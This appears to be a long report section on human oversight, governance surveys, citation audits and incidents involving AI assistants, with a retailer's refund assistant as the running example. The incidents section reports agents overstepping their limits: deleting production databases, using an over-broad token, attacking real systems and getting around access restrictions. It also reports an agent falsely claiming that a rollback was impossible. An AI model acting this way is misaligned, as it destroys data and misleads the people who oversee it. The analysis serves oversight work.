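People may be more careful when a decision seems to deserve attention. Users of the same tool approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most individual commands are harmless, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the retailer might benefit more from having an employee review the assistant's whole plan for a disputed case than approve each lookup and message.

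Approval prompts that people find useless can also lead them to turn on automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that users had enabled automatic approval in 80 of them and had faced uninformative prompts in 31.

### Uncertainty signals and independent judgement

Showing physicians where an AI answer is doubtful has helped them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians trained in AI worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval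 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't separate the effects of the two signals. The traffic light also gave the physicians a second opinion, so they may have learned something new instead of becoming more vigilant. Other models may detect a planted error more easily than a mistake they would have made themselves.

A general warning seems to have less effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who received a warning later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who received no warning. The two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong.

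Another method is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that earlier experiments found this reduces over-reliance, although people like it less than easier interfaces. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, since the physicians in the CORA study had all recorded an answer first and still gave up about a third of the right answers that CORA contradicted. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which diagnoses improved whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion.

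The retailer could hide the assistant's recommendation until an employee has read the complaint and chosen "fault" or "misuse". Doing this for every refund would take too long, but it might be worthwhile for expensive machines and disputed refusals.

### From short experiments to daily work

Most of these experiments lasted less than two hours, and wrong answers were often far more common than they would be in a working application. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were unsafe, and volunteers with the shortest prompt rejected 45% of the unsafe ones. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command among many safe ones, and they rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The tasks differed, but people are known to miss more targets when targets are rare. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a related theoretical result by Bastani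 and Cachon, that an organisation has to pay more to keep reviewers attentive as an AI system's errors become rarer.

Employees may check AI output more carefully than volunteers in an experiment. A volunteer loses nothing by approving a bad request, but an employee may have to explain it to her manager. She also learns over months which mistakes the assistant tends to make. However, she may have a queue of customers and no authority to overrule the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that oversight depends on errors being detectable, people being able to detect them, and interventions that work. Experiments usually guarantee a working intervention by giving participants a reject button.

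A trial in actual clinics found no sign that physicians copied an AI chatbot's assessments wholesale. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether the chatbot had assisted the consultation, and did little better than chance. However, the physicians may have ignored the chatbot's assessments instead of checking them.

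The retailer can measure how well its own reviewers catch errors by seeding the approval queue with fictitious wrong refunds and cancelling them before any money is paid out. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, their detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. If they also catch 30 real errors that month, there were probably about 50, so they missed about 20. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate, the number missed could be from about 7 to 53.

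Seeding may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but there is better evidence that it measures detection than that it improves it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that seeded defects can overstate detection, because people may find invented mistakes easier to spot than real ones. The retailer should therefore copy its seeded defects from mistakes its assistant has made, including some that an employee approved.

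## Surveys of organisations and audits of tools in use

The retailer can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in its approval queue. Most public information about other organisations' controls comes from asking them, and a firm that says it reviews AI output may never have counted the mistakes its reviewers miss. Outside auditors test a commercial product by asking it questions and counting the wrong answers, so their results don't depend on what the vendor or its customers believe about it.

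### Financial firms and their suppliers

In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate UK financial firms, published their fourth survey on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full version, which included the questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents. Firms could report more than one level of autonomy:

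| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. The first row includes systems that only give advice, which OpenAI's definition of an agent would probably exclude. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) recommends treating banks' claims about AI adoption with caution because the terms have no clear definition.

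Even counting plans for the next year, no more than 9% of these firms expected to use agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers. An assistant that pays refunds would therefore be unusual among them.

Although 94% of the firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems, and about half reported periodic reviews.

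Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news service 凤凰网财经, summarises a Financial Times report on the same survey, in which only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances.

The firms themselves reported all these figures to their regulators, so they had a reason to describe their controls favourably. The regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part, not as a full assessment of the sector.

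### Bank executives on autonomous decisions

The software companies SAS and Microsoft paid for a second survey from the same month, in which the research business FT Longitude questioned 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports that 76% expected AI to make autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale in their banks within five years, and 10% said it already did.

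This may be consistent with the UK figure of 2%, because the UK question concerned agents, while the executives were answering about AI in general, which includes the statistical models that banks have long used to score loan applications. A bank that lets such a model approve small loans automatically could truthfully answer yes to FT Longitude and no to the Bank of England. The 76% is also a forecast by people who may be keen on the technology, so it is better evidence of what executives hope for than of what banks will do.

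The sponsors benefit from some of the other results. SAS sells risk and compliance software to banks and Microsoft sells AI services, so both gain if banks conclude that they should spend more on governance. Gibson (2026), in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, lists the gaps that the survey found:

- 82% of banks had no fully operational, embedded governance processes for AI models.
- 81% did not monitor model drift in real time.
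- 42% had no defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses preset limits.
- 64% did not continuously retrain or update their models.

Continuous retraining is a doubtful measure of good practice. It keeps changing the model's behaviour, so a bank would have to repeat its regression tests each time. Banks that rent a language model usually can't retrain it at all.

The survey's most quoted finding is that 63% of executives would use a "black-box" model, one with little or no transparency, instead of an explainable one if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity. The question was hypothetical, and the stated benefits were a reason to say yes. An executive might accept an opaque model for managing the bank's cash but not for refusing a loan, where the law requires reasons.

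The executives' other answers suggest that they disagree about what a black box is. Gibson reports that 82% said their organisations already used generative AI for decision-making. If so, at least 19% of the executives work at a bank that uses generative AI in decisions but did not say they would accept a black box. Language models are opaque by the ISO/IEC definition, so presumably either some of these executives had a different definition in mind, or their banks use the models only to summarise documents for a person who decides.

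Accounts of the survey also differ on the type of model. Gibson writes that 92% of respondents had at least one *large language model* operating outside formal governance, while EconoTimes writes at least one *AI model*. The second claim is much weaker, since an AI model could be an old forecasting tool.

### How wording changes the result

Surveys give very different impressions of how many organisations govern their AI:

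| What respondents said they had | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards | 94% | UK financial firms |
| A dedicated AI model risk policy | 74% | Bank executives in 31 countries |
| An AI governance programme | 38% | Organisations surveyed by BSI |
| Fully operational, embedded AI governance processes | 18% | Bank executives in 31 countries |

The third figure comes from BSI's *Human by Design* (2026), which also reports that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year. BSI, the British standards body, sells certification and training, so it too has an interest in the result. The word "failure" could cover anything from a badly worded e-mail to a wrongly refused loan.

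The samples differ, but the second and fourth rows come from the same 300 executives. Most of their banks had a policy, but few had put one fully into practice. A buyer will therefore learn very little by asking a supplier "Do you have AI governance?" and would learn more by asking "When did you last stop the system, and how long did it take?"

Results on kill switches vary just as widely. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) describes a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks. The study's 72% is far above the 42% in FT Longitude's survey, perhaps because it combines two controls, kill switches and failure reporting. Neither figure shows whether the switches halt actions already under way.

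Few official surveys cover all four properties. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) draws on 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of businesses, a much better sample than those of the industry surveys. It has sections on AI policies and human oversight, but none on logs or explanations. Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan’s financial institutions use GenAI* (2026) reports a Bank of Japan survey in which over 90% of financial institutions used generative AI, and most considered it usable but in need of improvement in all areas.

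A global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance covers explainability as a concern rather than a practice. The law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* notes that respondents ranked lack of explainability among the main risks. Regulators, firms and vendors disagreed about explainability, accountability and how to share responsibility. This is difficult for a deployer who relies on a supplier's assurances, because the supplier may think the deployer is responsible for the same check.

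### Developers of working agents

Developers can describe how a system works more precisely than executives can. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had agents in real use and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. They based their main results on the 86 responses about systems in production or on trial.

These developers closely limit what their agents can do. In 68% of the systems, the agent takes at most about ten steps before a person has to intervene, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the order of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely. Some agents can only read data. One team's agent, for example, writes bug reports for engineers but can't change the live system.

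Among the developers who answered the question on evaluation, 74% relied on people to validate outputs, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined these methods. Two of the interviewed teams send answers to an expert when the judge's confidence is low, and also have people check a random sample of the answers for which its confidence was high. The random sample can reveal errors that the judge missed.

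Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with expected results. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B testing. Without a benchmark, a team can't easily count negative flips after an update. One team runs old models alongside new ones because upgrades break its agent.

The survey's percentages are less precise than they look. All the questions were optional, and only 31 people answered the one about evaluation. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 74% would be about 57% to 86%. They weren't, because the researchers advertised the survey at agent events, in an online course and on social media, so nobody can calculate a response rate. Amazon, Google, IBM and other companies that sell AI gave gifts to support the work, and some of the researchers work for IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues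 advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

In the same survey, 38% of developers ranked technical performance, including reliability, as their top priority, while only 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Compliance officers would probably have answered differently, so these figures don't show that the companies neglect governance. But the developers' priorities may explain why so many organisations have policies and so few have the tests to go with them, if the people who write the policies don't build the systems.

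The heavy use of human checking is the most worrying result, because nobody measured how many errors these reviewers caught. In the experiments described earlier, reviewers often accepted wrong answers and approved dangerous actions. Stopping an agent every five steps for human review provides little control if the reviewer is inattentive.

### Practitioners on explanations

Eleven of the 15 specialists interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) said the explanation methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. The researchers contacted 94 experts, of whom 14 agreed to take part, and found one more through a referral. They held the interviews between December 2023 and September 2024.

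Explainability was a main requirement in the work of seven of the 15 specialists, mostly in fields such as finance and medicine. It was an extra feature for five and neither for the other three. The specialists wanted explanations that were faithful to the model and easy to understand. They had trouble judging whether an explanation met either standard, because they had no agreed measures or benchmarks and seldom had human-written explanations to compare with. Some also found it hard to work out what the EU AI Act required of them.

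Most of the specialists used SHAP or LIME, two ways of calculating word-importance scores, mainly on models that sort text into categories. They used them, for example, to see why a model had accepted or rejected an insurance claim. Several considered these methods impractical for large language models, so the dissatisfaction may be greater among people who now build assistants. But 15 interviews, five of them with university researchers, can't establish how widespread it is.

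### Citation errors in commercial products

Many firms rely on suppliers' assurances, so they need to know how often those assurances are right. In the best-known test, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University put 202 questions to commercial legal research tools and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, did so on 43%.

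LexisNexis had advertised its linked legal citations as free of hallucinations. That claim could still be true of the links themselves, but a lawyer is likely to read it as a promise that each case supports the sentence that cites it. The questions were harder than ordinary work, and some contained false premises, so the rates don't show how often the tools mislead lawyers in practice.

Those results are out of date, as both products have changed since. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three other legal products and ChatGPT on about 200 research questions. The four products scored between 74% and 78%, compared with 69% for a group of lawyers. Lexis and Westlaw were not in the comparison, so it doesn't show whether they had improved.

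*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), by Liu, Zhang and Liang, is the main early audit of search tools. People checked the answers that four products, including Bing Chat, gave to 1,450 queries. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and a serious problem with sources in 31%. The broadcasters are not neutral judges, because they compete with these assistants for audiences and supply much of the material the assistants use. They also tested free consumer versions, which a company would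 not normally build on.

In medicine, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a model to check whether cited sources supported answers to 800 questions, and its verdicts agreed with doctors' consensus 88% of the time. About 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

These rates can't be ranked because the researchers counted different things. If each statement a tool makes has an independent 95% chance of being supported, and a typical answer contains six statements, about 26% of its answers will contain at least one unsupported statement. For the same tool, a vendor could correctly report 5% by counting statements and an auditor 26% by counting answers.

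### Which properties organisations measure

Organisations report measuring some of the four properties much more than others, and outsiders have found problems with all of them:

| Property | What organisations report | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 11 of 15 specialists found their methods insufficient | Commercial tools cited sources that did not support their statements |
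| Consistency | 19% of bank executives reported real-time drift monitoring | Leading models often failed tasks that they had solved on another attempt |
| Controllability | 68% of agents stop for a person within about ten steps | Six agent frameworks could report a cancellation while an action still took effect |
| Auditability | 94% of UK financial firms have AI policies | Some agent logs looked complete but were missing replies |

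Of the four requirements, consistency is the one organisations come closest to measuring, because ongoing monitoring produces data. But drift monitoring tracks whether average behaviour changes over time, and could miss an assistant that gives two identical customers different answers on the same day. For controllability, developers mostly describe how they designed the system, and executives say whether a switch exists. The figures for auditability are the weakest, because none measures how many firms have tried to reconstruct an old decision from their logs.

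The outside evidence has gaps too. Auditors have concentrated on citations because anyone with a subscription can check them. Testing a stop button or a log requires access to the application, so most results on these features come from research software rather than systems that companies run.

The retailer can audit a supplier's assistant itself before signing a contract. It can ask the assistant 200 real customer questions and have two employees independently check whether each cited clause supports the reply. If 34 replies fail, the error rate is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 23%, which is precise enough to reject a supplier that promised 2%. The retailer can repeat the test after every update.

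## Incidents and what they show about the four requirements

An audit can estimate how often a system gives wrong answers, but some weaknesses become apparent only after a system has misled a customer or destroyed data. Tribunals, companies and journalists have described a few such incidents in detail. Each incident shows that a particular failure can happen in real use, and most also show which safeguard was missing.

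### A chatbot's wrong answer about a fare

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights after their grandmother's death. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline did not accept claims after travel. When it refused to pay, Moffatt brought a small claim in British Columbia.

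In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

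The website was inconsistent because it gave two answers about the same rule. The chatbot's reply even linked to the page with the correct rule. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information there, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. A retailer therefore can't assume that a link to the right policy excuses a wrong answer, although the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

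The main evidence of what the chatbot had written was Moffatt's screenshot. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the decision mentions no log from the airline. The airline also provided no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers inferred that the evidence would not have helped its case and accepted Moffatt's figure. A company that can't produce its record of a disputed conversation risks a similar inference.

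In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The decision does not record whether the airline made the update. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Moffatt used the chatbot almost three weeks before ChatGPT was released, so the case is better evidence about who is liable than about how language models fail.

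### False references in a consultant's report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system behind rules that can cost job seekers their welfare payments. Deloitte's final report, dated July 2025, cited books and articles that do not exist and quoted words that do not appear in the court order it cited. The report cost about US$290,000, according to Fortune (2025). The errors became public after Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, alerted the media.

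An official checked the footnotes three days before delivery, according to e-mails released by DEWR. The official listed nine problems with links under the heading of formatting, including three links that led to a "page not found" error. Checking links could not have caught the invented books, because Deloitte had cited them without links.

When a journalist asked about the references on 22 August, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist pointed to the invented quotation, which was in the body of the report. Deloitte had attributed it to paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs.

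Deloitte then disclosed to another department that staff had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. In a letter released by DEWR, a senior official objected that Deloitte had never told her department this. Her department had agreed to AI use only for analysing computer code. Deloitte had also acknowledged that its staff had not followed its policy on telling clients about AI use.

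The citations failed as explanations because readers could not use them to find out what the report's claims were based on. Anyone could prove this by looking up the references, but it is harder to tell what Deloitte's staff had originally relied on. Deloitte had cited one invented book in six footnotes, with different page numbers, and replaced all six citations with the same real book chapter. Perhaps staff had used that chapter from the start and the AI tool had garbled its title.

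That explanation is less convincing for another correction, which replaced an invented article about lessons from the social security system with two articles, one of them about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office. This correction looks more like post-rationalisation by people rather than by a model.

Deloitte had the report reviewed under its chief risk officer, corrected the references and the court summary, and maintained that the report's findings were unaffected. DEWR asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. Deloitte also added the approved AI use to the report's description of its methods. Its letter listing the changes does not mention adding the use of AI for citations, which had probably caused the errors.

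The department's officials also checked the references one by one. They found, for example, that Deloitte had swapped the first names of two authors and attributed a Senate report to the wrong committee. Their notes mostly cover whether each source exists and whether its details are right, which is quicker to check than whether the source supports the sentence that cites it. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) needed further corrections in February 2026, four months after the department published the revised version.

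### Instructions that did not limit access

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no more changes, but the agent deleted data from the production database, which holds the application's live data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Replit was using the same database for previews, testing and production. The agent therefore had access to the live data throughout the freeze, and the instruction was the only safeguard. The application was a demonstration, but Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

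According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would separate the development and production databases, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem, NDTV reported.

Replit now states in its documentation that the agent can't modify the production database. Permissions enforce this limit, rather than an instruction to the agent, but the agent can still affect production indirectly. When a user publishes an application, changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables, carry over to production. If the agent deletes a table during development and the user publishes without noticing, the live table could be deleted too. The user is then the last safeguard, and people often approve harmful actions when they are shown too little about them.

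A similar loss occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, whose software runs car-rental businesses. A coding agent using Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database, which was hosted by the cloud provider Railway. According to Railway's account, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a deletion command. The token, which works like a password for programs, was valid for everything in the account.

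PocketOS's founder agrees about the token but puts more of the blame on Railway. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* explains that the company created the token for routine work on web domains, and that Railway did not warn that the token could also delete data. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make that option obvious.

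Railway also had a deletion safeguard that covered only its website. If a person deleted a database there, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, but a deletion command sent through the API took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and now applies the delay to API deletions and backups too.

Railway has an interest in how people understand the incident, and its post promotes several Railway products. Abdelwahab writes that the predefined tools in one of these products make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". This is too strong, because an agent can do damage with a tool it is allowed to use, such as a refund tool. His admissions about the token and the missing delay are more credible, since they count against his company and match the founder's account. He says the agent judged deletion to be a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem, but readers can't check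 this because the post includes only the command and not a transcript.

In both cases controllability failed because the agent had more access than its task required. The retailer can check for the same weakness by listing every password and token its assistant's software can read, then trying a forbidden action with each one on a test copy of its systems. It should test every route to the payment system, not just the refund tool.

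### What the agent said about its own failure

After the deletion, Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. SaaStr says the agent made the false statement because it lacked access to Replit's documentation about backups. If so, the agent could not have known whether a rollback would work, but it answered as if it knew. A user who believed it might have given up on data that was still there.

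The agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the incident 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes, according to Tom's Hardware. It wrote this explanation after the incident, so panic may not be the real reason. Lemkin could check the agent's statement about rollback by trying to restore the data, but he had no comparable way to check its statement about panic. The shared database explains much more about how the loss was possible, and Replit could confirm that explanation without asking the agent.

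Investigators can sometimes test a model's account by changing the circumstances it refers to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The instructions described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. The obvious explanation was that the models believed the targets were not real.

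To test whether Claude Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the setting was a simulation, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that it was not. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked. The belief may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

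### Records that nobody had read

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had assigned the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records.

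Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this and similar cases into four categories:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

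Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction that blocks its task instead of stopping. The false tip does not fit this description well. The model's job was to invent and perform tasks on live websites, so filling in a form was close to what Anthropic had asked for. The more obvious failure was a lack of control, because nothing outside the model prevented it from submitting the form.

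Keeping records did not lead to prompt detection in the cybersecurity cases either. Anthropic found three of the four incidents by searching about 141,000 stored transcripts. The search left out some transcripts and missed the other incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August while preparing material for outside evaluators. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further incidents of similar severity.

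These systems were auditable in the sense that investigators could eventually establish what had happened. Detecting problems quickly also requires someone to decide in advance which events need attention and who will review them. The retailer's software could send an employee a daily list of every payment above a set amount and every message to someone other than the customer. The retailer would then discover a false report to the police the next day, even if nobody read the full logs.

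Anthropic has since cut off live web access during its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). It is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Removing access is more dependable than changing the training, but a company whose assistant needs the web can't do it. Such a company could instead let the assistant read web pages but require approval before it submits a form.

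### Why incidents are hard to count

None of these accounts gives how often similar systems worked without trouble. Coding agents deleted live data at two companies within nine months, but that could mean two failures in a thousand comparable sessions or two in a hundred million. Many other deletions may have gone unreported.

The way incidents become public also skews which ones are known. The failures at Air Canada, Deloitte, Replit and PocketOS came out because a customer, an academic and two software founders noticed them and were willing to pursue them in public. A passenger who received the same wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot but never applied for the fare would not appear in any record of incidents. Destroyed data is more likely to be discovered than a false statement, because the owner soon needs the data.

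Companies that report on themselves choose what to include. In its October report, Anthropic did not name the affected organisations and gave less detail about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These reasons are sensible, but the omissions prevent outsiders from checking Anthropic's conclusion that the cases had minimal impact. The false tip is an exception because the police made their own statement.

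Public incident databases can preserve early mistakes. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's monitor of AI incident news, states that the agent deleted all the backups and caused significant data loss. But according to Tom's Hardware, PocketOS's founder announced on 27 April, the date of the entry, that Railway had recovered the data. A researcher who relied on the entry would overstate the damage.

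The retailer can calculate a failure rate for its own assistant because it knows how many conversations the assistant has handled. Counting only complaints would underestimate the rate, so employees should also read a random sample of conversations.
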